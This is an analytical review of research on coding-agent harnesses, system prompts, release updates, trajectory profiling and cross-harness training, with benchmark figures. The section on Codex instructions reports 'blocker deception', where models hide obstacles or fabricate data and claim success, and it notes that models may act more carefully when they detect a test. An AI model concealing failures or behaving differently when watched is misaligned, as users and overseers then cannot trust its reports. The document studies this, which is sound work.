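If two identical runs disagree on about 14% of tasks, as in Liu and Han's tests, the experiment would detect a steady rise of about 4 points from the first release to the last roughly four times in five. The result is therefore good evidence against a large improvement, at least for this model on these tasks. It is much weaker evidence about any single update, because two equally good releases would score more than 4 points apart over a quarter of the time.

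The experiment may also slightly underrate the later releases. Every task had a ten-minute limit, and a harness that makes twice as many tool calls is more likely to run out of time. Alibaba may have been adjusting Qwen Code to newer models than the one tested. And much of the work on a coding agent goes into things that a bug-fixing benchmark doesn't measure, such as security or support for extensions. Still, a user who mainly wanted bugs fixed with this model would have done about as well with an old version, using roughly half the tokens.

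Ben Sghaier and colleagues also looked for what distinguished the better releases from the worse ones. Releases with many new features tended to solve more tasks (ρ = 0.438, where 1 is a perfect match in rank), but they used more tokens. Releases made up mostly of bug fixes used more tokens without solving more tasks. Releases that deleted a lot of code used fewer tokens. A correlation of 0.438 across 35 releases would arise by chance slightly less than once in 100 tries, but the researchers examined 22 such factors, so one or two of the links they found could easily be due to chance.

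The researchers' findings about which parts of the harness are risky to change are more believable because they match Anthropic's experience. Updates were most often associated with worse results when they changed the code that communicates with the model or the context management. The bug that deleted Claude's reasoning involved both. In Qwen Code, too, every harmful change the researchers traced had passed the project's automatic checks. Those checks establish that the program works as written, so they can miss a change that gives the model less of what it needs.

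Developers also release updates often. Counting previews, Alibaba released about ten versions of Qwen Code a week, and OpenCode's developers released 18. Microsoft's code editor VS Code averaged 0.8. A month-long evaluation of Qwen Code could span more than 40 versions unless the researchers use the same version throughout. If they publish a score with only the model's name, readers can't tell which version of Qwen Code produced it.

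### Removing most of Claude Code's system prompt

In July 2026, Anthropic made a much bigger change to the prompt than the word limits. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding tests.

Anthropic deleted only some of that text. It shortened other parts and moved others elsewhere, so that they enter the model's context only when needed.

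| Earlier prompt | After the change |
|---|---|
| Detailed instructions on code review and on checking work | Skills that the model loads when it needs them |
| Advice on tools, repeated in the system prompt and the tool descriptions | Tool descriptions only |
| Examples of how to use tools | Tools whose options make their use clearer |
| Strict rules about comments and planning documents | A general instruction to match the surrounding code |

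Anthropic also stopped sending the full definitions of some tools with every request, and the model now searches for them when it needs them. The 80% therefore applies only to the system prompt, and the total text Anthropic gives the model shrank by less. If Fable 5 loads the code-review skill before reviewing a change, it may read much the same advice as before.

The change to the rule about comments shows what Anthropic hoped to gain. In the old prompt, Anthropic told the model to write no comments by default and never more than one short line. This was wrong for some users and some very complicated code, but Anthropic accepted this because older models wrote so many incorrect comments. In the new prompt, it asks the model to match the surrounding code's amount of commenting, naming and style, so a project with long explanatory comments should now get more of them.

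A coding test is a poor way to find out whether that worked. Hidden tests run the code but don't check the comments, so a model could go back to writing bad comments without lowering its score. The tests also wouldn't detect an unwanted planning document left in the repository.

Rare accidents are harder still to measure. Anthropic says it wrote some of its early, strict guidance to prevent disasters such as deleted files. If an agent without such guidance deleted something important in one job out of 1,000, a run of a 500-task benchmark would include no such accident about 61% of the time, and a single accident would lower the score by only one task. A company with many users would see such accidents every day.

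"No measurable loss" also depends on how thorough the tests were. Anthropic had found no loss from the word limits either, until it ran a broader set of tests. It then promised to run a broad set on each model whenever it changed the system prompt, so it probably tested the July cut more strictly. But Anthropic hasn't named the July tests or published the scores, so nobody outside the company can tell whether they would have caught a 1-point drop or only a 5-point one.

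Thariq Shihipar, who wrote the July post, makes a stronger claim in The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*. Shihipar says that the newest models "want a smaller system prompt" and that examples hold them back, because the models are more imaginative than the examples. In Shihipar's account, early models needed short prompts full of examples and prohibitions, better models could follow longer prompts, and the latest models need shorter ones again.

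That may be right, but an unchanged score supports only the weaker claim that the models didn't need the missing text to pass the tests. If the long prompt had been holding them back on coding tasks, shortening it should have raised the scores. The long prompt could still have done some harm. Anthropic found requests in its own logs where the system prompt, a skill and the user's message contained conflicting instructions about comments or documentation. The model usually worked out what the user meant, but it needed more reasoning. Harm of this kind would show up first as extra time and tokens, and Anthropic reports neither for the shorter prompt.

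### Instructions in Codex about reporting obstacles

In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in two tests the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduced these omissions.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls the habit "blocker deception". It matters because users often read only the agent's final message. An agent might fail to open the customer file it was supposed to test with, make up a few customers, and report that the import works. The user would then have no reason to check.

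On most of OpenAI's other alignment tests, the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra, so the change was fairly specific. The habit came with the new models, and OpenAI corrected part of it in the harness. Someone who judged GPT-6.2 Astra only by its behaviour in Codex would therefore overestimate how forthcoming the model itself is. A company that runs the model in its own harness doesn't get this correction unless it writes instructions similar to Codex's.

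Pass rates wouldn't reveal either the problem or the fix, since the repository is the same whether or not the agent admits what went wrong. The instructions could also have a side effect that OpenAI's two tests might not reveal. In Gloaguen and colleagues' experiment, agents told that they could leave code alone did so too often. An agent told to report obstacles might similarly fill its reports with trivial ones, and users would soon stop reading the reports.

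The tests may also not reliably predict behaviour in real use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. A model that detects signs of a test may report more carefully than it would in real use, with or without the new instructions.

### Why 22 words can matter more than most of a prompt

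When Anthropic added 22 words, a score fell, but when it removed most of the prompt three months later, nothing measurable changed. These results need not conflict, because an instruction's length is a poor predictor of its effect. The measured effect depends on how often the instruction applies, whether the model would have behaved differently without it, and whether the test can detect the difference.

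The limit of 25 words applied between tool calls, so it affected the model throughout every job. Agents can easily make 80 calls on a hard task. To take an invented example, if the limit caused one extra fatal mistake in every 2,000 steps, about 4% of the 80-step jobs that would otherwise have succeeded would fail. A slight handicap at each step can therefore add up to a drop like the one Anthropic saw. Advice on code review, by contrast, affects only jobs that involve review.

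The limit also made the model write less than it would have by itself. Anthropic says that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it smarter on hard problems. A likely reason is that the model uses the text between tool calls to work out what a result means and what to try next. That text stays in the conversation, so the model can also refer back to it many steps later. Anthropic hasn't tested this explanation, but it fits the bug in March, when Claude also got worse after losing its earlier reasoning.

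Much of the text that Anthropic removed in July was redundant. A second copy of the advice on a tool changes nothing if the model already follows the first, and a rule against bad comments does little once a model has learned to write good ones. Where the model still needed the information, as with code review, it could load a skill. The parts of the prompt that still changed the model's behaviour may have affected things that coding tests don't measure, such as comments.

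The wording of an instruction also matters. "Match the surrounding code" lets the model decide what a particular file needs, but the 25-word limit between tool calls had no exceptions, so it applied equally to a simple file listing and a confusing test failure. The limit on the final reply made an exception for tasks that needed more detail.

The right instruction also depends on the model. Anthropic wrote the word limits to deal with a quirk of Opus 4.7 but also applied them to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 scored 3% lower in the same test. In July, Anthropic shortened the prompt only for its more advanced models. A developer who uses the short prompt with an older or smaller model may bring back the mistakes that the longer one prevented.

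Anthropic now requires changes meant for one model to apply only to that model, and it still tests each line of the prompt by removing it and measuring the effect. These tests should catch another instruction like the word limits. They are less reliable for deciding what to delete, because when two lines do the same job, removing either one has little effect and both look unnecessary. The same is true of duplicate parts of a harness.

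## What the record of an agent's actions reveals

An agent's trajectory, the ordered record of its messages, tool calls and results, shows working habits that a pass rate leaves out. Researchers now compare hundreds of thousands of trajectories. In the same harness, models with nearly the same score work quite differently. Changing the harness also changes how a model works, mostly where the new harness offers a different tool for the same task.

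Some earlier comparisons couldn't separate the effects of the model from those of the harness. Rombaut gives the example of a study that compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet in OpenHands with DeepSeek-V3 in Prometheus, so any difference in behaviour could have come from either the model or the harness.

### From a log to a profile

Raw logs are hard to compare across harnesses because each harness has its own tools. One agent opens a file with a reading tool, and another runs a shell command that prints lines 1 to 80. Counting tool names would make these look like different behaviours, though both agents are reading a file.

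Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, avoid this problem with a parser, a program that uses fixed rules to sort every tool call into one of ten kinds, such as searching, reading, editing, running tests or reviewing the changes so far. They applied it to 143,209 trajectories from SWE-rebench, a benchmark of tasks drawn from recent activity in open-source repositories. The trajectories cover 117 models in 125 configurations, each a model with a particular harness, reasoning effort and sampling settings.

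Once the actions have common labels, we can count them. Suppose an agent searches, reads, reads, edits, tests, edits, tests and inspects its changes. Three of its eight actions (38%) are exploration, two are edits and two are tests. We can also measure order by counting how often the agent switches to a different action, which here is six of seven transitions. If it had made both edits before running both tests, the shares would be the same but it would have switched only four times. Averages of such numbers over many tasks make up a behavioural profile.

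To estimate how often the parser makes mistakes, Badertdinov and Golubev had six language models label 500 actions, and treated a label as correct when at least five agreed. The parser matched 82.4% of those labels on the kind of action, and 77.5% when it also had to get three further details right, such as whether the file was a test. The sample deliberately included many rare and ambiguous commands, so the parser probably does better on ordinary runs. Errors that affect one model more than another are a bigger worry. For example, GPT models often edit files with short Python scripts, and if the parser missed some of those edits, GPT models would appear to edit less than they do.

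### Equal scores, different habits

Badertdinov and Golubev then looked for pairs of configurations with different models, the same harness and pass rates within 1 percentage point of each other on at least 50 shared tasks. They found 60 such pairs and compared them on six habits:

- the number of actions per run;
- the share of actions that search or read;
- edits to files other than tests;
- test runs;
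- immediate repeats of a failed command;
- actions after the last successful edit or passing test.

Two batches of runs from a single agent will also differ a little. As a control, the researchers took four of an agent's five runs on each task, randomly split them into two halves, and compared the halves as if they came from different agents. They did this 100 times for each configuration.

| Habits that differ | Two halves of one agent's runs | Two models with matching scores |
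|---|---|---|
| At least one | 30.5% | 100% |
| At least two | 6.4% | 100% |
| At least three | 0.8% | 96.7% |

The 30.5% is about what chance should produce, but chance can't explain the figures in the right-hand column. Each habit gives a false alarm roughly 6% of the time, so with six habits, about 30% of comparisons will have at least one false alarm.

The table doesn't show how large the differences are, because even a small one will be detectable with five runs on each of 50 or more tasks. In individual cases, they can be very large. On a task from the PyPSA software library, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both succeeded in all five runs in the same generic harness, but Opus averaged 62.4 actions and 12.4 test runs, while Sol averaged 15.0 and 3.4. On a task from an astronomy project that both models also solved every time, Opus finished one run by testing the part it had changed, running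 the whole test suite and checking the repository's status. Sol ran one set of relevant tests and stopped.

Badertdinov and Golubev picked these cases as illustrations, but the contrast also holds across a panel of 110 tasks, where Opus 5 averaged 47.6 actions and Sol 12.8. Part of that gap may come from reasoning effort, since Opus ran at high effort and Sol at medium. GPT-5.5 went from 24.2 actions to 43.4 when the researchers raised its effort from medium to extra high. The 60 pairs weren't matched on effort either. GPT-5.4 and Sol are a fairer comparison because both ran at medium effort in the same harness, and Sol, the newer model, still took about half as many actions (12.8 against 24.4).

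*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* reaches a similar result from about 154,000 trajectories of 38 models. It used a language model to label the actions, so mistakes in Badertdinov and Golubev's parser can't explain both findings. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same pass rate on SWE-bench Verified, but they tested their work differently. Opus ran the project's existing tests mainly in the second half of its work. Gemini wrote its own throwaway tests almost from start to finish, and ran the existing ones only near the end.

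The same paper measures how often an agent undoes good work. It defines a distance that starts at 1 and reaches 0 when the agent's changes include everything in a known correct fix. The distance rises if the agent deletes a correct line, and any rise above the run's lowest value so far counts as backtracking. Average backtracking peaked at 0.047 for Gemini and 0.014 for Opus, so Gemini backtracked about three times as much on the way to the same score.

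All 38 models ran in the same harness, but not all of them got the same prompt. The researchers gave Claude models a numerical target, such as making at least 50 tool calls. Gemini and Grok sent empty calls when given a number, so the researchers instead asked them to use tools as much as possible. Some of the difference between Opus and Gemini could therefore come from the prompt.

### One model with different tools

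Badertdinov and Golubev also include a few models that ran in two harnesses. The table shows how two of these models edited files. Native editing means using the harness's own edit tool, and shell redirection means writing text into a file from the command line. Other methods account for the remaining edits.

| Share of edits (%) | Native editing | Shell redirection | Python script |
|---|---|---|---|
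| Claude Opus 4.7, generic harness | 37.0 | 24.4 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 92.4 | 5.4 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.5, generic harness | 0.5 | 14.9 | 69.0 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 30.9 | 7.1 | 54.6 |

Both models used native editing much more in their own developer's harness than in the generic one. But editing also depended on the model. In the generic harness, GPT-5.5 made 69% of its edits with Python scripts, compared with 5% for Opus. Even in Codex, GPT-5.5 used scripts for over half its edits. Neither model ran in the other's native harness, so it is unclear whether Claude Code would have changed GPT-5.5's editing as much as it changed Opus's.

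A strong model may get nearly the same result whichever method it uses. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han removed the editing tools from Claude Code in one test and the shell in another. In both tests, Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual score on the 45 hard tasks. By contrast, Mistral's model lost 23 points in Fan and colleagues' experiment when it had only a command line.

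The figures for Opus 4.8 are more useful for separating the harness's effect from the model's, because Opus 4.8 ran at high effort in both harnesses on the same 110 tasks.

| Claude Opus 4.8, high effort | Generic harness | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per run | 33.2 | 39.8 |
| Share of actions that read files | 25.8% | 23.9% |
| Share of actions that edit files | 16.1% | 17.1% |
| Share of actions that inspect changes with Git | 3.9% | 1.3% |
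| Reads that print a range of lines from the shell | 61.0% | 2.8% |
| Test runs with the short-output option | 96.2% | 97.7% |

The way Opus read files changed almost completely, but the share of its actions spent on reading and editing barely changed. It also kept asking for short test output. That habit is fairly new in the Opus line (Opus 4.6 did it in only 23% of test runs in the generic harness), so the model seems to have learned it in training. The smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

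Reasoning effort changed the number of actions more than the harness did. In Claude Code, raising effort from low to extra-high increased Opus 4.8's actions per run from 31.3 to 54.4. More than half of the extra actions were searching and reading. The agent ran tests 5.4 times per run instead of 4.7, a difference that could be chance. But the share of runs in which it reviewed its changes after the last edit rose from 13% to 67%. If one agent seems more careful than another, the reason may be a different effort setting.

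The harness leaves a much bigger mark on a small model. Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, ran versions of Qwen3-8B in several harnesses and compared how often they took each kind of action. Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 for identical profiles and 1 for profiles with nothing in common:

**divergence = H(average of the two profiles) − average of H(first) and H(second)**

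H is entropy, which rises as an agent spreads its actions more evenly across the different kinds. If one agent spends 80% of its actions reading and 20% editing, and another does the reverse, they are 0.28 apart. If the splits are 53–47 and 47–53, they are only 0.003 apart.

For a given version of the model, any two harnesses were between 0.17 and 0.35 apart, while two versions in the same harness were never more than 0.003 apart. This is strong evidence that the harness shapes behaviour, but it doesn't show that the harness matters more than the model. The two versions were almost the same model, since they started from the same checkpoint and differed only in a round of reinforcement learning. Claude and GPT would be much further apart. Qwen3-8B also solved fewer than one task in ten on average, and a model that fails most tasks may depend more on the input the harness gives it.

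*Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) reports similar distances for older models, measured with a tool called ProcGrep. One model in two harnesses had a divergence of 0.53, about the same as different generations of one model family (0.52). A model trained on another's trajectories had a divergence of only 0.25 from its teacher. The 0.53 figure is an extreme case, though. It comes from Claude 3.5, the only model in the study with two harnesses, and one of those was Agentless, which scripts the work and so leaves the model little room for habits. Agentless averaged 13 steps whether or not it solved the task.

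### Recognising a model by its habits

If an agent's habits come from its model, software should be able to identify the model from the agent's trajectory. Oderinwale's software did this for ten older agents with 85.7% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. But three of the ten were each the only agent using their harness, so the harness alone would have been enough to identify them.

Badertdinov and Golubev avoided this problem in one test by using 13 configurations that shared the same harness and the same tasks in five programming languages. A profile built from three of the languages identified the right configuration in the other two 88.5% of the time, compared with 7.7% for guessing. So the habits persist when the language changes, at least within that harness.

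*Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduces LIDAR, the most accurate system so far. LIDAR is meant for customers who suspect that a provider is secretly serving a different model from the one it advertises. It gives the agent three small tasks, each in two versions.

- **Verify:** The agent fixes a function that mishandles blank text. One version also asks it to run the tests.
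- **Recover:** The agent runs the tests and then fixes a bug. In one version, the first test run fails with a temporary error.
- **Resolve:** The agent rewrites a function to match a specification. In one version, an outdated test contradicts the specification.

LIDAR records whether the agent checks its work after the last edit, whether it retries after the temporary error or looks for a cause first, and whether it follows the specification or the test. It turns these and other observations from the six runs into 272 numbers, then finds the model whose earlier runs match most closely.

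LIDAR identified which of 24 models from eight families was running the agent 91.4% of the time in OpenCode, 96.3% in mini-SWE-agent and 98.9% in OpenHands. Guessing would be right 4% of the time. The best of three rival methods, which compare models' text replies, scored between 67% and 81%. Besides the agent's actions, LIDAR measures how the agent writes about its work, such as whether it announces a plan to test. The organisation of the trajectory supplied about 28% of the evidence, and the rest came from the agent's commands, its decisions on the tasks and its messages.

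LIDAR is less reliable when a run might come from a model that is new to it. In a test that included such runs, it correctly identified the model in 71% to 76% of the runs by known models, and wrongly attributed 12% to 15% of the runs by unknown models to a known one.

LIDAR's accuracy shows that models behave differently from one another in a given harness, but not that a model keeps its habits in a different harness. Wang, Xie and colleagues built separate references for each harness, so LIDAR compared an agent in OpenCode only with other agents in OpenCode. If a model always tested its work in OpenCode and never did in OpenHands, LIDAR could still recognise it perfectly in both, because the method relies only on consistency within each harness. The researchers say they haven't tested LIDAR in a harness for which it has no references.

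In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to tell six models apart by their clicks, scrolling and timing as they browsed the web in two harnesses. When trained and tested on the same harness, it scored about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, where guessing would score 0.17. The score fell to between 0.10 and 0.21 when it was trained on one harness and tested on the other. Training on both harnesses brought it back to between 0.74 and 0.81.

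Models' habits could carry over between harnesses and still produce this result. Suppose model A runs ten tests per task and model B runs five, and a second harness halves both numbers. Software trained in the first harness would label A as B in the second, because A now runs five tests, even though it still runs twice as many as B. The browser study is especially open to this problem because it relied heavily on the time between actions, which a harness can change for every model at once. One of its two harnesses also gave the models only screenshots, while the other added the page's text.

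### Which habits follow the model

The evidence so far suggests that the available tools largely determine how an agent carries out a step, while the model has more influence on which steps it takes and how many. Whether an agent edits with native tools or the shell, and how it opens a file, change with the harness. The amount and timing of testing and the balance between reading and editing seem to follow the model. So does the choice of method where the harness leaves several open, as with GPT-5.5's Python scripts. The harness hardly affects which files an agent ends up editing, since Liu and Han found that these files overlapped about as much after a harness swap as after a rerun. The total number of actions and the final review of changes depend heavily on reasoning effort, so a comparison that doesn't control for effort can't attribute them to the harness or the model.

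This conclusion has weaker support for the model than for the harness. Many comparisons show that models differ within one harness, but the evidence that a model keeps its balance of reading and editing in another harness comes mainly from Opus 4.8. A weak model like Qwen3-8B seems to keep much less of that balance.

It is also unclear whether the way an agent fails comes from the model. Vats and Golev found that each of their three harnesses had its own pattern of failures, which appeared with both of the models they tested. Zhao, Li and colleagues, in *Failure as a Process* (2026), ran seven models in three harnesses and found that the leading cause of failure in all 21 combinations was the agent misusing the information it had. But that cause accounted for between 44% and 80% of failures, so models and harnesses could still differ considerably in the rest.

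An experiment that ran every model in every harness could settle most of this. Testing six models from different developers in four harnesses, with five runs on each of 50 tasks, would take 6,000 runs, a small fraction of what Badertdinov and Golubev analysed. At least two of the harnesses should be native ones, so that GPT runs in Claude Code and Claude runs in Codex. Each model should also run at two effort levels, because one developer's "high" may not match another's. This would double the total to 12,000 runs.

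The researchers could then split the variation in each habit into a model effect, a harness effect, an interaction between the two and chance, as others have done with pass rates. If the model determines the number of test runs, the models should rank in roughly the same order by that number in all four harnesses. If the number depends on the pairing of model and harness, the order will change more between harnesses than between reruns.

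They could also repeat the browser test more fairly by training the software on three harnesses and testing it on the fourth, after subtracting each harness's average for each habit. This would remove any shift that affects all the models equally, such as a harness halving how much every model tests. If the software still couldn't identify the models, their habits would be specific to each harness.

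The researchers could also separate the effect of the tools from that of the prompt by running each harness without its editing tool, and then with a short neutral prompt. If Opus uses Claude Code's editing tool only because it is available, changing the prompt should make little difference.

Liu and Han plan to release the full trajectories of their OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent runs, along with the sequence of tool calls from Claude Code. Anyone could then run these through Badertdinov and Golubev's parser, which is already public.

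## Moving prompts, harnesses and trained habits between setups

A team with a coding agent that works well will eventually replace part of it, because a better model comes out or another harness costs less. Whatever the team tuned for the old setup may then stop working, and how it fails depends on which part they replaced.

| What stays | What changes | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Model | An instruction corrects a habit that the new model doesn't have |
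| Harness | Model | The new model doesn't know the harness's tool names or edit format |
| Model | Harness | The model learned habits in the old harness during post-training, and they don't suit the new one |

### Prompts written for another model

Few studies directly measure the effect of moving a prompt from one model to another. In one example, *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* kept a minimum number of tool calls for Claude models but dropped it for Gemini and Grok because they sent empty calls.

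Developers seem to expect a prompt written for one model to work less well with another. OpenCode and Hermes, for instance, vary their prompts by model. The technical report *GLM-5* (2026) describes running the model on SWE-bench Verified in OpenHands with instructions tailored to GLM-5. If a rival model ran with the standard instructions, part of any lead GLM-5 had would come from the prompt.

Information about the task itself seems to carry over much better. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) had several models write repair plans for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A small open-weight model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, then tried to carry out the plans in Claude Code.

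| Who wrote the plan | Pass rate of Qwen3-Coder-30B (%) |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B itself | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 49.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.2 and 56.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.8 and 57.8 |

(The two Claude figures come from different settings for which model Claude Code uses for minor jobs.)

Thangarajah and colleagues attribute the 15-point gain to better planning. But the planner could explore the repository for up to 500 turns before writing anything, so Sonnet may well have solved much of the task by naming the faulty function and describing the fix in its plan. The researchers also suggest that Sonnet's plans beat those of Opus, the stronger model, because they were more explicit and suited a small model better. That may be true, but Sonnet's lead of 2 to 4 points is weak evidence for this explanation, because two runs of the same agent often differ by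 2 points.

### Tool calls in the wrong format

A model calls a tool by writing text that the harness parses as a request. Many harnesses use JSON, a data format in which every double quotation mark and line break inside code must be written with a backslash. Others have the model put the code between tags, unchanged. A model trained on only one format may make small errors in another, and the harness then can't run the command.

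Alibaba's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) reports how often each model tested produced a correctly formatted tool call, using prompts and tool formats copied from five coding products.

| Correctly formatted calls (%) | Product 1 | Product 2 | Product 3 | Product 4 | Product 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.0 | 14.0 | 41.8 | 29.8 | 77.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8 | 61.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 91.0 |
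| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98.0 | 87.0 | 100.0 | 92.5 | 91.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 91.0 | 64.0 | 100.0 | 94.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 98.0 | 83.0 | 98.0 | 91.5 | 93.0 |

GLM-4.7 got every tool call right in one format and none in another. In a harness that required the second format, it would fail every task, however well it understood the bug. GPT-5.2 was a strong coding model but averaged only 49%, so the test measures familiarity with particular formats more than programming skill. Qwen3-Coder-Next's high score is unsurprising, because Alibaba designed the test and trained the model to handle different formats.

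When Alibaba's researchers increased the number of tool formats in the training data while keeping the amount of data the same, the model's pass rate on SWE-bench Verified rose. Harness developers can also fix a format mismatch by translating the model's calls or by offering the kind of edit tool it was trained to use.

### Models trained on one harness's records

Developers of open-weight models often fine-tune an existing model (train it further) to imitate records of successful agent runs. Most of the large public collections of these records come from OpenHands. To find out what happens when the resulting models are used in other harnesses, Thangarajah and colleagues compared four fine-tuned models with the two original models, again on SWE-bench Verified.

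| Pass rate (%) | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (starting model) | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego, from Qwen3-32B | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| SERA, from Qwen3-32B | 54.2 | 33.4 | 35.8 | 26.4 |
| Nex-N1, from Qwen3-32B | 50.5 | 50.8 | 26.2 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (starting model) | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius, from Qwen3-30B-A3B | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

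The Nebius model scored 29 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands, and Nex-N1 scored 35 points lower. SWE-Lego lost 44 points in OpenCode, mostly because OpenCode couldn't read its tool calls. The two models they were fine-tuned from varied less across harnesses, by 21 and 14 points. Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes models depend on a particular harness.

The table supports a weaker conclusion, because a model that scores 29% has fewer points to lose than one that scores 53%. Relative to its OpenHands score, Qwen3-32B lost the most in mini-SWE-agent. It kept 28% of that score, while the three models made from it kept 71%, 49% and 31% of theirs.

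In 15 of the 16 comparisons, the fine-tuned model also beat its starting model in the same harness. The exception was SWE-Lego in OpenCode. But the gains varied widely, and fine-tuning added 24.5 points to the Nebius model's score in OpenHands and 6.4 in mini-SWE-agent. The fine-tuned model is still the better choice in mini-SWE-agent, though it is unlikely to come close to its published score there.

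The real losses are probably smaller than these scores suggest, for two reasons. The fine-tuned models' OpenHands scores come from their developers, while Thangarajah and colleagues tested the models in the other three harnesses themselves. SERA's published score was also measured with a context window twice as long as the one it was trained with.

SERA and Nex-N1 at first crashed in Claude Code before their trained habits could affect the results, because they were trained with about 32,800 tokens of context and Claude Code reserves up to 32,000 for a single reply. The researchers had to extend the models' context to get any score. They also tried Codex but left it out because it froze after 10 to 18 exchanges with the substituted model.

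### Training on plans from Claude Code

Thangarajah and colleagues suspect the habits that transfer poorly between harnesses are mostly about planning. Claude Code and OpenCode can have the model write a plan before it edits anything. OpenHands spreads planning through the work, and mini-SWE-agent has no planning stage. A model trained in one of them also picks up less visible habits, such as when to stop exploring and how to react to a failed step.

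To fix this, they train the model on records that contain explicit plans. To collect these records, they built DCAS, a program that translates messages between a harness and the model's server, so that Claude Code can run with any model. They had GLM-4.7 write a plan for each task and then carry it out, and kept 576 runs that fixed the bug. Then they fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B on those runs and tested it in three harnesses, with and without asking it to write a plan first.

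| Pass rate before and after fine-tuning (%) | No plan | With its own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (used in training) | 42.8 → 52.8 | 48.2 → 55.8 |
| OpenCode | 46.0 → 47.6 | 47.4 → 49.4 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 35.4 → 39.2 | 37.2 → 42.4 |

The scores rose in both unfamiliar harnesses, so the model learned something more general than Claude Code's tool names. Thangarajah and colleagues report gains of 3.4 and 7.0 points, but those figures compare the trained model, given a plan, to the untrained model without one. When both models have a plan, the gains are 2.0 and 5.2 points, and the smaller one could easily be due to chance.

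This training didn't make the model less dependent on its harness. The gap between its best and worst harness grew from 10.6 to 13.6 points without a plan, and from 11.0 to 13.4 points with one. The model improved most in the harness it had trained in, which is the pattern the training was meant to fix.

The trained model was also tested in a later release of Claude Code, where it scored 54.6% without a plan and 57.2% with one. The harness update therefore didn't undo the training. But the untrained model has no score on that release, so it isn't clear how much of the result comes from the training and how much from the update.

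Planning probably doesn't explain most of the original losses either. When the researchers asked the Nebius model to write a plan in OpenCode, its score rose from 35.8% to 38.0%, recovering about 2 of the 14 points by which OpenCode trails OpenHands. A version of Qwen3-Coder-30B trained only on the planning stage reached 53.8% in Claude Code without being asked for a plan. But that stage contains about 25 recorded turns per task, much of it spent exploring a repository with Claude Code's tools, so the model may have just learned to use the tools. Training a version only on the editing stage would help separate the two explanations, but the researchers leave that for later work.

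### Training in several harnesses

One way to keep a model from getting too used to one harness is to train it in several. Alibaba took the training records for Qwen3-Coder-Next from six harnesses: SWE-agent, mini-SWE-agent, OpenHands, Claude Code, Qwen Code and Terminus. Alibaba found that adding records from one harness steadily improved the model's results in that harness but helped much less in others. Training on SWE-agent records carried over moderately well to OpenHands, but training on OpenHands records carried over poorly to SWE-agent.

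Alibaba's finished model did about equally well on SWE-bench Verified in three harnesses, scoring between 70.6% and 71.3%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranged from 68.4% to 76.0% in the same three. Alibaba had trained its model on all three, among others, so these results don't show how it would do in an unfamiliar harness.

The model's scores were less even across harnesses on other benchmarks. On bugs in several programming languages, it scored 64.3% in OpenHands and 56.2% in mini-SWE-agent. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, it scored 36.2% in one version of Terminus 2 and 25.8% in Qwen Code, Alibaba's own harness. Sonnet 4.5 also did much worse in Qwen Code (37.1% against 51.7%), so the harness probably explains more of that gap than how Alibaba trained the model.

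In a more controlled test, Le and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning on attempts from Aider, OpenHands, Qwen Code and SWE-agent, then tested it in those four harnesses and in a minimal fifth one that they had kept out of the training.

In this kind of training, an attempt counts as good or bad relative to other attempts at the same task:

**advantage = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ group's standard deviation**

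The reward is 1 if the attempt solved the task and 0 if it didn't. An attempt has a positive advantage if its reward is above its group's average, and training makes the actions in such attempts more likely. The researchers had to decide which attempts to group together. Suppose every attempt at a task succeeds in OpenHands and fails in Aider. If each harness has its own group, every attempt is average and the model learns nothing from the task. If all the harnesses share a group, the OpenHands attempts get a positive advantage, but perhaps only because OpenHands made the task easier.

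Le and colleagues trained one version of the model with separate groups and another with shared groups. The advantage was zero for 55% of the attempts with separate groups and for none of those with shared groups.

| Change in pass rate from reinforcement learning (points) | Separate groups | Shared groups |
|---|---|---|
| Four training harnesses, average | +0.48 | +0.77 |
| Unfamiliar harness | −0.03 | +0.13 |

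None of these changes is clearly different from zero. Averaged over all tested versions of the model, the pass rate was 9.3% in OpenHands and 2.1% in Aider, a far larger difference than any from the training.

This is a fair warning against assuming variety will solve the problem, but a weak test of what a large developer could achieve. The model solved only about 6% of tasks on average in the training harnesses, so a gain of 0.77 points is a relative improvement of more than a tenth. The training also covered only 183 tasks. Le and colleagues didn't train a version in a single harness, so they can't say how much the variety contributed.

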